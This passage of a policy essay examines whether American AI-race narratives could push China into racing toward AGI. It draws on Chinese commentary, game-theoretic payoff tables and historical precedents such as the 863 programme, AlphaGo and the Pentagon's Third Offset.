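Readers of Chinese finance sites had already seen the idea. In August the Sina Finance columnist Yu Huashen (余华莘) had drawn on *Situational Awareness*, an essay written to help America prevail over the CCP, to explain existential risk and recursive self-improvement. Yu thought that Aschenbrenner's infrastructure forecasts had roughly held up and that safety measures were lagging badly.

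### The two autumn meetings

The governments meanwhile made some progress on matters that required little mutual trust. Xi's state visit to the White House on 24 September produced the agreement on dialogue and misuse, as well as steps towards an incident-reporting hotline. Xiao Qian and Qi Haotian had recommended something similar to the hotline, and Amodei later praised the plan, citing the White House's fact sheet on the visit.

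The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That would go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Both statements come from the American side, and China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is unclear what the guardrails are or whether Beijing would describe the military point the same way.

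Trump had also changed his tone since September, when he dismissed AI's critics. By November he was saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". By then a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. This answered Xin's complaint better than anything Washington had offered in September, though nothing the two presidents announced would limit how fast either country builds AI.

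### Believing the warning and doubting the speaker

Readers can believe a danger is real and still suspect the company warning about it, because a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit or use it to gain an advantage. Some Chinese writers did both. An article by a writer called Sleepy, which Huxiu republished on 14 September, described Coxon's resignation and Amodei's fears at length. It cited a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, and compared those odds to Russian roulette. It then noted that Anthropic was planning a share sale at a target value of 2 trillion dollars and that stricter rules might protect the leading companies from competitors.

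Someone who believes AI is dangerous might agree to slow down if they trust the Americans, but if they think the Americans mean to monopolise it, they have a good reason to want a Chinese Mythos, which is roughly where Hu ended up. Suspicion does the most harm to proposals that depend on verification. Beijing can write rules for its own developers and answer a hotline without believing anything Amodei says, but it can't let foreigners inspect its laboratories without some trust in the Americans. Singer also calls the science of verifying such commitments nascent, even where companies are willing.

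Anthropic has since done one of the things Ma said no company would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic acted without waiting for China or its American competitors, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay would be.

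A determined sceptic could still argue that the delay involved little sacrifice. Smaller-scale research continued during it, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Ma's prediction was wrong about Anthropic, but Amodei still holds the position that made Chinese readers suspicious in September.

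## The argument that race narratives make themselves true

Some critics of the race narrative think that, besides making Chinese readers suspicious, it could persuade their government to start racing when it had not been. The American claim that a race was under way would then become true. This argument depends on a chain of assumptions, some much weaker than others.

### Prophecies, forecasts and dilemmas

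The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay for a false belief that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the belief true. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it doesn't hold enough cash to pay everyone at once. The person who started the rumour can then cite the failure, in Merton's words, "as proof that he was right from the very beginning."

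Applied to AI, the argument is that China was not trying to reach AGI first when Americans began to describe a race, and that it started trying because of what they said. If Beijing would have started at the same time anyway, the Americans predicted the race without causing it, just as someone predicting the bank's failure would have if the bank really had been insolvent. China would have an AGI programme in either case, so the existence of one would not by itself settle the dispute.

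A security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps frighten another into responding, can start from a false story about a rival, but it doesn't need one. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978. Suppose the United States, for defence, builds an AI that finds flaws in its own networks. The same system can find flaws in Chinese networks, so China builds one too. Each government may be right about what the other can do, and neither needs to have read an essay about a race to feel threatened.

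Mirror imaging is the mistake of assuming that a rival reasons as you do. Transformer accuses American policymakers and technology leaders of turning China into "a two-dimensional mirror" for their own dreams and fears of AGI. Lu Chuanying may have made a similar mistake when he read the work of several administrations and private companies as a single ten-year American plan.

A self-fulfilling prophecy starts from a false belief, which mirror imaging can supply, but people can misjudge a rival for years without changing its behavior. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Even if Altman was wrong about China, he made the claim privately to American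 officials, so Beijing had nothing to react to.

### How the argument developed

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including conflict and corner-cutting on safety, and looked for ways of talking about AI that would encourage cooperation. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the story of an AI arms race was based on a mistaken view of the risks and created new risks.

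The argument became more pointed in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project. Within a week the pseudonymous writer Gwern had warned in a thread that advocates of a race might create the one they claimed to be avoiding. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces almost the whole thread. Gwern drew on remarks by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just visited Beijing, and concluded that China had no crash programme for AGI and saw little need for one. In Gwern's account, China's leaders cared more about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and nobody there would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic support from the top. China could use a strategy analysts call fast following, letting the Americans take the risks, then copying what worked and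 producing it more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did with Tesla's electric cars.

Gwern's summary went beyond what Hsu had said. In his podcast, Hsu reported "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and said it had national plans for the data centres, chips and electricity it would need. In a later clarification, which a commenter posted under Larks's article, he added that government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier, although few people at the top of the government expected either doom or a singularity. The difference matters because Gwern's account suggests that a frightening American project could provoke serious effort from a country that is barely trying, whereas Hsu described one that is already trying and thinks it can keep up without panicking.

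During a two-week trip to China, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, asked people what would make Beijing take AGI seriously. Most did not know. One suggestion was that a prominent, state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily backfire, and that Americans who wanted to keep their lead would do better to say nothing. If Washington started such a project anyway, he thought it would need much stricter export controls. These conversations were informal, and the suggested trigger was a government project, which is a much stronger signal than an essay recommending one.

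In December, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made the worry into a more formal argument. Katzke and Futerman assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understood this. An American project could then avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals had not recognised the importance of superintelligence, if the project stayed secret, or if the rivals thought they had a good chance of winning. They thought secrecy unlikely, given the size of the data centres, and if the rivals had not recognised the importance of superintelligence, the United States would have nobody to race.

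This last step works against anyone who justifies an American crash programme by pointing to an existing Chinese one. It works less well against Aschenbrenner, who wrote of what would happen "if and when" the CCP woke up to AGI. He wanted the United States to be far ahead by then, and a government can sensibly prepare for something that hasn't happened yet. But he still needs to explain why those preparations wouldn't prompt the CCP to act sooner.

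Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still was one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the companies racing to AGI were mostly American and were racing each other. He made a similar case that September in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He did consider it plausible that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. A government that came to believe this would have a strong reason to hurry, which is why he calls the story a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

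By 2026 this had become a common academic criticism. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge anthology thought the framing was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could become self-fulfilling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* in October 2026, after Trump had declared that whoever wins AI wins. They still saw no obvious public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they thought China might feel compelled to try if the race narrative took hold.

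### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. American claims about the race reach people who make decisions in Beijing.
2. Those people take the claims as evidence of what the United States intends, or of how much is at stake.
3. The claims tell them something that American actions had not already told them.
4. The added fear changes Chinese policy.
5. The change makes the original American story true.

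Someone who gave each step a 70 percent chance and treated the steps as independent would give the whole argument about a 17 percent chance. The steps aren't independent, since officials who take American writing seriously are also more likely to act on it. Even so, modest doubts about each step add up to a larger doubt about the whole argument.

The claims probably reach Beijing in some form. A leader doesn't have to read *Situational Awareness* to learn that prominent Americans want to win an AI race, because institutes such as CISS summarise foreign debates and the American president has made the same point publicly and emphatically. But the leadership may see something very different from the technology news coverage that Duff collected, and Hsu's remarks suggest that ideas about a singularity lose support as they move up the hierarchy.

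It is much less clear what decision-makers conclude from such claims. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Chinese analysts also have good reasons to doubt that the essays describe American policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

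Matt Sheehan doubts that the Party sees AI the way the race narrative assumes. He told Transformer that the Party's leaders have long asked what the technology can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years. On this view, AI is a tool for development, and a short lead would not decide who rules the world. China's economic planning agency has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A leader who thinks this way could read Aschenbrenner's essay as a sign of American excitement about technology and see no reason in it to race.

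The best reply is that a reader can reject one message in these writings and believe another. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nonsense may still believe that Americans seek dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025 when the US government released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is a direct account of American words weakening the Chinese case for caution, but it comes from one person and concerns an official plan, so it is weak evidence about the influence of essays.

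Most sceptics doubt that words add anything to actions. A sensible official will give more weight to an export ban, which takes chips away from Chinese companies, than to an essay. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which Washington tries ever harder to hold back Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. This could happen even if nobody in Beijing read American forecasts. People Hsu met in China told him the chip controls had only helped Chinese companies, and he thought the threat had forced China's chip industry to coordinate.

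But the same action can have different motives. Washington might restrict chips to slow Chinese weapons, to protect a commercial lead or to keep China from reaching AGI. The motive matters to Beijing because it affects whether any concession could end the controls. Hsu said the Biden administration had imposed them because it believed AGI was just around the corner and hoped to cripple China until America got there. He is not a Chinese official, but his explanation shows how a theory about AGI can make a trade restriction look like a bid for permanent superiority.

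Writing about a race can also lead to actions that help create one. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that Washington's general concern about misuse of AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. One fear was that China would reach AGI first, and he links this thinking to the export controls of October 2022. Aschenbrenner's essay and the other four texts came too late to have caused those controls, but their central idea was already circulating. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar effect on American regulation, with officials and companies using arms-race rhetoric to argue against rules for AI. The paper calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice".

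This indirect route is more plausible than the direct one because it doesn't require anyone in Beijing to believe an American essay. Americans come to believe the race narrative, Washington acts on it, and China responds to those actions. Softer language would therefore help only if it led to different policies. An administration that kept the same controls but spoke more politely would probably not reassure anyone.

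Whether added fear would change Chinese policy depends partly on what is holding China back. If the main obstacle is a shortage of chips, a more frightened government could still not train much larger models, though it might subsidise chip factories, seek arms control or, in the worst case, sabotage American projects. But it could also take existing chips from many companies and give them to one project. Transformer considers centralised computing power necessary for a serious state-led AGI effort, and saw no concerted move by Beijing to achieve it. A change of mind at the top could matter a lot if Gwern is right that people are waiting for a signal from there, but would probably matter less if Hsu is right that the government is already coordinating.

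Americans who expect a race could also mistake other Chinese AI activity for one. Amadori and colleagues cite a trillion-yuan Bank of China commitment to AI and robotics as a sign that superpower governments are growing more interested in AGI and superintelligence. But that kind of money could go to factory robots. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its strongest models, LessWrong users argued in the comments on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* about whether Gwern had been refuted. One thought that DeepSeek did not show "China" racing, just as the work of some American companies did not show the United States racing, though it had probably made the CCP more interested in AGI. Another asked what evidence would count against this view. People who believe in the race should have to answer that question too. Ordinary AI subsidies are not good evidence of a race, but a state-run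 project with AGI as its stated goal and a large share of the country's chips would be.

The process can continue even if one side wrongly concludes that the other is racing. If Washington mistakes ordinary Chinese spending for an AGI race and starts a crash programme, Beijing faces a real American programme.

### A two-player example

A simple game shows when beliefs about a rival could start a race. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back, without knowing what the other will do. Each country values the outcomes as follows:

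| This country's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A country that races alone does worse than it would if both sides held back, because even the winner takes risks. Katzke and Futerman name three: war with a rival, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. But if the other side is racing, joining in is better than being left behind.

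Let *p* be the chance that the other side races. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*. Racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is better when 4 − 4*p* > 3 − *p*, or when *p* is below 1/3.

The game has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria. If both sides hold back, neither gains by starting to race, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma. Depositors in Merton's bank face the same situation, since they do best if everyone leaves their money in, but each should withdraw it if enough others will.

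Suppose Beijing sees a 20 percent chance that Washington will race. Holding back has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so Beijing holds back. If American writing raises its estimate to 40 percent, the expected payoff is 2.4 for holding back and 2.6 for racing, so Beijing races. Once Washington responds by racing too, the prediction of a race has come true, and each country gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

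Changing the payoffs can change the result completely:

| Assumption | Holding back is worth | Racing is worth | Holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 4 − 4*p* | 3 − *p* | if *p* is below 1/3 |
| Holding back against a racer pays −6 | 4 − 10*p* | 3 − *p* | if *p* is below 1/9 |
| Racing alone pays 5 | 4 − 4*p* | 5 − 3*p* | never |
| Holding back against a racer pays 2.5 | 4 − 1.5*p* | 3 − *p* | always |
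| Every outcome with a racer pays 2 less | 4 − 6*p* | 1 − *p* | if *p* is below 3/5 |

The −6 stands for the belief that losing means permanent subordination. A Chinese government that still sees a 20 percent chance of an American race now expects 2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it races, even though it has learned nothing new about American intentions. An essay on decisive strategic advantage could therefore do harm even if its readers think Washington is disorganised. It would also make an agreement harder to keep, because each side would have to be almost 90 percent sure the other will hold back, compared with about 67 percent before.

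If the payoff for racing alone is 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side races whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The race narrative then makes no difference, because Beijing would race even if it were certain that Washington would not. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND paper, *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*, that analyses the contest this way. Qi Haotian takes a broadly similar view, that neither country is content with the current balance.

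The fast follower in Gwern's account would have a payoff of 2.5 for holding back against a racer. If China can copy American results cheaply, watching is better than joining the race, and Beijing has no reason to hurry however determined the Americans are. An article in Lawfare supports this view of the technology, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge of AI leaks easily. According to the race narrative, however, a short lead could become permanent. Persuading a fast follower of that would do far more damage than telling it that Americans want to win, which it may already assume. But chips are harder to copy than methods, so a Chinese planner may doubt that following is safe even without reading American writing about a race.

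Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about restraint than the first three rows suggest. They argue that a race is so dangerous that governments could cooperate without anything like perfect verification. The payoff table in their paper doesn't match their text. As printed, it gives 2 to a country that cooperates while the other defects and nothing to the defector, so cooperating would always be best. Swapping those two numbers makes cooperation better as long as the chance that the other country defects is below 8/9. The threshold is that high because mutual cooperation gives each country 10 in their example, while a country that holds back against a racer gets only 1 less than it would by racing too. That is a small penalty for being at a rival's mercy, which they elsewhere treat as a worst case.

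Another of their examples is closer to the dispute. In it, Washington thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5 percent, it would hold back. The decision depends on Washington's estimate of what China will do, and the race narrative includes such an estimate.

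Each government may also misjudge which outcome the other prefers. China might prefer mutual restraint but believe that the United States would rather race alone and win. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer a deal once American victory is clear could easily give that impression. China would then race because it expected the United States to, even if most American officials privately preferred restraint. An essay is more likely to have this effect if Chinese readers think its author speaks for the US government.

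### Capabilities and the value of winning

American products may frighten Beijing more than essays or export controls. Gwern makes this point while arguing against a race. Once one country has AGI and shows it in public, others know it can be built, have better hints about how, and can try to steal or imitate it. Chen Yixin's essay on national security lists Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks, which suggests that weaker systems can cause alarm too.

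If predictions influence people more when the facts are uncertain, race essays probably had their best chance of influencing Chinese policy in 2024 and 2025, when AI's military importance was harder to judge. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts debated whether the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself was more dangerous. By late 2026 a Chinese official could learn a good deal from what American models could do, but those abilities revealed little about what Washington would do with a permanent lead.

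Some advocates of racing might still favor it even if they accept that it could provoke China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* calls this position the "race thesis": building AI that could give America a decisive strategic advantage is its best way to make its values prevail, even if rivals respond with their own efforts. Creating a competitor may seem acceptable if America wins anyway.

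Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the winner would do next. If America reached AGI a year before China and Xi declared a national emergency, Washington could attack Chinese AI programmes with cyberweapons, seek a ban on rival AGI backed by air strikes, share its technology in return for restraint, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China caught up. Gwern thinks advocates of racing should say which of these they expect and why a government would actually do it. Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he would offer China, but Beijing would have to accept permanent inferiority and trust a promise that America could break at will.

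### Would China race anyway?

Hsu says he has thought for more than a decade that competition between the United States and China is unavoidable. China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI, and its commercial and military reasons for wanting better models do not depend on American forecasts. If those reasons are enough to produce a race to AGI, the race narrative is a forecast of that race, though its date may be wrong.

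Even if China would compete anyway, it could do so in very different ways. It might follow a year behind through many private companies, or it might put much of its computing power into one secret state project. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the first kind of competition in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. In his account, China plans to work hard at catching up on chips and is most likely to dominate in applications. American talk of a race could still turn that strategy into a crash programme, or lead Beijing to start one a year or two earlier than it otherwise would have. The prophecy would then be partly self-fulfilling, and even a small change in timing would matter if leads of a few months could be decisive.

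The argument is also weaker if a race does not require China to take part. American companies already compete with one another, and the belief that China is competing can make them and their government move faster whether or not Beijing reacts. The harm to safety may be much the same, but only half of the narrative would have come true, because the United States would be racing against an opponent that had not joined in.

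### Scenarios that might encourage caution

A prediction can also change people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Stories about AI escaping control might work like this, because they make racing look bad even for the winner. The last row of the table represents this effect by subtracting 2 from the value of every outcome in which anyone races. A country should then race only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance that the other will race, up from 33 percent in the original game.

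*AI 2027* contains both kinds of message. Its race ending is a strong argument for restraint. In its slowdown ending, according to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay that calls the scenario speculative science fiction, safety regulation leads to a benevolent AGI. A Chinese official would also notice the coup against the Party. The scenario therefore makes both racing and losing look worse, and its overall effect depends on which danger a reader finds more believable. Chinese readers who saw only AI Era's version, which removed the rivalry, got mostly the warning against losing control.

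Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation complicates Todd's advice to keep quiet, because it assumes that both governments understand what superintelligence could do. A Chinese government that has never taken the subject seriously has no reason to start a crash programme, but it also has no reason to accept inspections or limits on training. Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if leaders had disagreed widely about how destructive nuclear weapons were. He thinks a large gap between the two countries' beliefs about AI could also undermine deterrence and agreements. Sharing evidence about loss of control would narrow that gap with less risk of provoking a race than promising to win would. However, Amodei's experience in September suggests that the two messages are hard to separate once the same person delivers both.

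The disclaimer that Kokotajlo and his co-authors put in *AI 2027* defends them against the charge of recommending a race, but not against the charge that they might help to cause one. People who spread a rumour about a bank can help to make it fail without wanting it to. The verified deal in their 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a better reply, because in a trust dilemma a believable story about restraint can help to produce restraint. That would require Chinese readers to believe that Washington might keep such an agreement, and American readers to believe the same of Beijing.

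## Earlier cases of American programmes prompting Chinese ones

China has started technology programmes in response to American ones before. Three cases since the 1980s are documented well enough to show roughly what Chinese officials and their advisers were reacting to, how long they took to respond, and how closely the Chinese programme resembled the American one.

### Star Wars and the 863 programme

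In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became known as Star Wars because some of its proposed weapons would have been in space. On 3 March 1986, four veterans of China's weapons and space programmes sent Deng Xiaoping, the country's top leader, a proposal to track other countries' strategic technologies. One of them, the optics specialist Wang Daheng, had drafted it. According to Yin Chuanhong's profile of Wang, the proposal bypassed the usual channels and reached Deng through Wang's assistant, who was Deng's son-in-law.

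In a covering note, the scientists told Deng that other countries were responding to the SDI and that China should find a suitable response too. Their proposal went well beyond missile defence. According to Liu (2019), in *863计划* ("The 863 programme"), they argued that China could not buy real high technology abroad, that a late start would be hard to make up, and that China should put its existing experts to work training the next generation. Yin quotes their warning that China might fall too far behind ever to recover. The fear of falling permanently behind was therefore familiar in Beijing decades before Aschenbrenner applied it to AGI.

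Deng endorsed the proposal on 5 March and told officials to decide quickly. Chinese accounts often stress those two days, but the programme still had to be designed. Du Xiangwan (2019), who led the programme's laser experts, writes that more than 200 scientists spent over half a year reviewing it. The leadership issued the plan on 18 November, and work began in February 1987, almost four years after Reagan's speech. The name 863 comes from the year and month of the letter.

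The Chinese programme looked very little like the SDI. Xinmin Weekly (2019) lists seven fields, with biotechnology first, followed by space, information technology, advanced defence, automation, energy and new materials. The order astonished biologists, since China's modern biotechnology industry had produced nothing as recently as 1980. Deng added the rule that the programme should combine military and civilian work but put civilian work first. When officials asked Wang Ganchang, the nuclear physicist among the four, how much money was needed, he hesitated for a long time and suggested 200 million yuan a year. The leadership granted 10 billion yuan, then only about 3 billion dollars, for a programme it expected to take about 15 years. That was more than three times the yearly sum he had suggested.

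The Americans had no working missile shield in 1986, so the scientists were responding to an announcement and the money behind it. A Chinese science-funding journal reported in 1989 that American defence research spending had jumped from 15.1 to 39.9 billion dollars to support the SDI. But Europe had also started a joint technology programme, Eureka, and Japan had adopted a ten-year science policy. Liu and the Shanghai broadcaster Kankanews mention both alongside the SDI. Together, the three programmes gave scientists a much better reason to worry than Reagan's speech alone would have.

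Accounts of the letter also differ on how much the SDI mattered. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* traces the programme to a worldwide technological revolution and the competition it brought. RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) describes the letter as a warning that decades of military work had crippled civilian science. Du links the programme to a reform of Chinese science that the government had announced in 1985. All the Chinese accounts call for some caution because political authorities vet official histories, as Kulacki and Lewis (2009) point out in *A Place for One's Mat*, their study of the space programme. The SDI probably influenced when the scientists wrote and gave them an argument Deng would take seriously, but the programme's contents were largely determined by China's own needs.

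Chinese weapons scientists followed the SDI's hardware separately. In 1990 Ren Guoguang, of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, reviewed the contest between two American designs for a ground-based laser. Du, a senior adviser at the same academy, writes that Chinese weapons designers later had to keep the country's nuclear deterrent effective against American missile defences. A military threatened by such defences usually looks for a way to defeat them before it tries to build its own.

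### AlphaGo, the White House reports and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in an extract published by Asia Society, put the Chinese audience at more than 280 million. Later that year the Obama White House published three reports on AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to match the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's premier AI innovation centre by 2030.

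The main evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. In a New York Times report reproduced in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), they said Lee's defeat had profoundly affected Chinese politicians and opened the way for new funding. They compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The professors were closer to the process than most people who have written about it, but AI professors also have a professional interest in an account that supports more funding for AI. Two weeks later, CNAS (2017) called AlphaGo a second Sputnik and cited the same two professors, so the many later repetitions of the comparison add less support than the same number of independent accounts would.

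The argument that the White House reports prompted China's AI plan rests on how similar the documents are. In Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania wrote that a reader might understandably think the Chinese drafters had the American reports on their desks. Both governments wanted more long-term research funding, closer cooperation with companies, more trained specialists and measures to deal with lost jobs and other risks. Kania, who helped translate the plan, told The New York Times that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for it (*As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*).

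The drafters very likely read the American reports, since Chinese institutes follow American policy closely. But Allen and Kania cite no drafter who said so, and almost any government that wanted to promote AI would fund research and train specialists. An unusual phrase or target shared by the reports and the Chinese plan would be stronger evidence of copying. Parts of the plan also reflect the Chinese government's own concerns, such as using AI for surveillance and building an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

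The timing also weakens the case for an American cause. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) lists several Chinese policies that came before the White House reports. Two of them, issued within five months of the match in Seoul, mentioned AI or robotics.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Baidu's chief executive campaigns for a national "China Brain" project |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 includes robotics and intelligent manufacturing |
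| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Beijing issues a three-year plan for AI infrastructure and industry |
| August 2016 | The five-year science plan includes robotics and big data among its new megaprojects and calls for progress in AI |
| Late 2016 | The White House publishes its three reports |
| March 2017 | The premier mentions AI in his annual report for the first time |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats the Chinese champion Ke Jie |
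| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national plan |

China was publishing policies on AI and robotics so often that one was bound to appear within months of almost any American event. Kania thinks government policy may partly reflect lobbying by companies such as Baidu. A report for the Future of Humanity Institute compares the 2017 plan with earlier Chinese science plans and other countries' AI plans, and warns against treating it as the whole of China's strategy. AlphaGo and the White House reports may well have made the plan larger and more urgent, but China would probably have had some national AI policy without them.

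If the drafters did copy the Americans, they copied advice that treated AI as an ordinary industry. The first White House report said that general AI was unlikely to arrive soon, and none of the reports said that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. The reports also noted, encouragingly for Chinese readers, that by 2013 China was already publishing more papers than the United States on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI.

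### The Third Offset and "intelligentized" warfare

The Pentagon's Third Offset strategy is closer to the AGI texts, because it openly described a contest with China. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced it in November 2014 as a plan to preserve American military superiority through new technology, including robotics, autonomous systems and big data. Its name referred to two earlier efforts to offset an adversary's strengths, the first with nuclear weapons and the second with precision weapons and stealth.

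Chinese military writers responded almost at once. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, cites an article from the same month by two air force academics, who thought the plan would be very expensive and doubted that the United States could keep a lead when technology spreads so easily. A professor at a military academy called the strategy "Cold War thinking" in a journal tied to the Ministry of State Security. Engineers at a state missile company thought electronic warfare was central to the strategy, and that Russia's jamming of Ukrainian satellite navigation had pushed the Americans towards smarter weapons.

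In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017), Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the military's main research academy, counts hundreds of Chinese papers on the subject. He divides their authors into those who saw the strategy as a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms, those who saw it as a hoax to hide American weakness, and those who saw it as a genuine attempt to stay ahead. Similar suspicions appeared a decade later in Chinese writing about AGI.

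Fan expected China to go its own way rather than compete technology by technology. He wrote that the previous American offset had helped to ruin the Soviet economy, and that China would not "follow the track of the overturned cart." China was also 20 to 30 years behind in fields such as semiconductors and commercial aircraft, so a direct contest would have favoured the Americans. Yet his lists of American priorities and probable Chinese investments both include unmanned systems and undersea warfare, so China could reject a race in principle and still end up buying many of the same things.

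By 2016 Chinese officers were writing about "intelligentized" warfare (智能化), in which AI would matter as much as information technology had in earlier wars. Kania found that the American strategy had influenced this thinking. Officers had studied it closely, along with an older Pentagon project to help commanders predict how a battle might develop. They borrowed the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, and one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. A Chinese patent for controlling several drones at once also used this distinction.

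AlphaGo seems to have impressed Chinese officers even more than the Third Offset, in which the Pentagon had described what it hoped to do with AI. They had now seen a machine beat a master at a game they already associated with strategy. Officers held high-level seminars on the match, and one commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The concept of "intelligentization" also had Chinese roots. The military had been describing its modernisation in stages for years, and one general listed them as "digitalization", "networkization" and now "intelligentization".

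The two militaries also had different needs. Kania thought the Chinese military's lack of combat experience partly explained its interest in using AI for war games and training. She also thought its habit of concentrating decisions at the top could either attract senior commanders to AI advice or make them unwilling to trust machines with those decisions. In a later article, whose abstract Erickson (2021) reproduces, she expected the Chinese approach to differ from the American one but described its aim as overtaking the US military. She also found that Chinese military writers used the term inconsistently, so its use alone is weak evidence of any particular weapons programme.

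### State programmes and private essays

In all three cases, people used the American example to promote their own goals. The weapons scientists wanted national support for research, AI professors and companies wanted funding, and military theorists were already looking for the next stage of modernisation. In 1986 the decisive step was a letter passed through a son-in-law. If an American text about AGI ever contributes to a Chinese programme, it will probably be because a respected Chinese scientist cites it to argue for something they already want.

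The responses were also broader than the American efforts that prompted them. China responded to an American missile shield with a programme that put biotechnology first, and the plan it issued after a computer's victory at Go covered farming and medicine. Judging by these cases, an alarmed Chinese government would be more likely to increase support for AI in general than to copy the AGI Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended.

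But most writing about AGI gives Beijing much less to react to. Reagan and Hagel could direct federal money and the armed forces, and anyone could check that AlphaGo had won. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had no such authority and described events that had not happened. Chinese coverage reflects this difference. *People's Daily* and the military's newspaper covered the Third Offset, but Duff found almost no state-linked coverage of the four AGI essays he studied.

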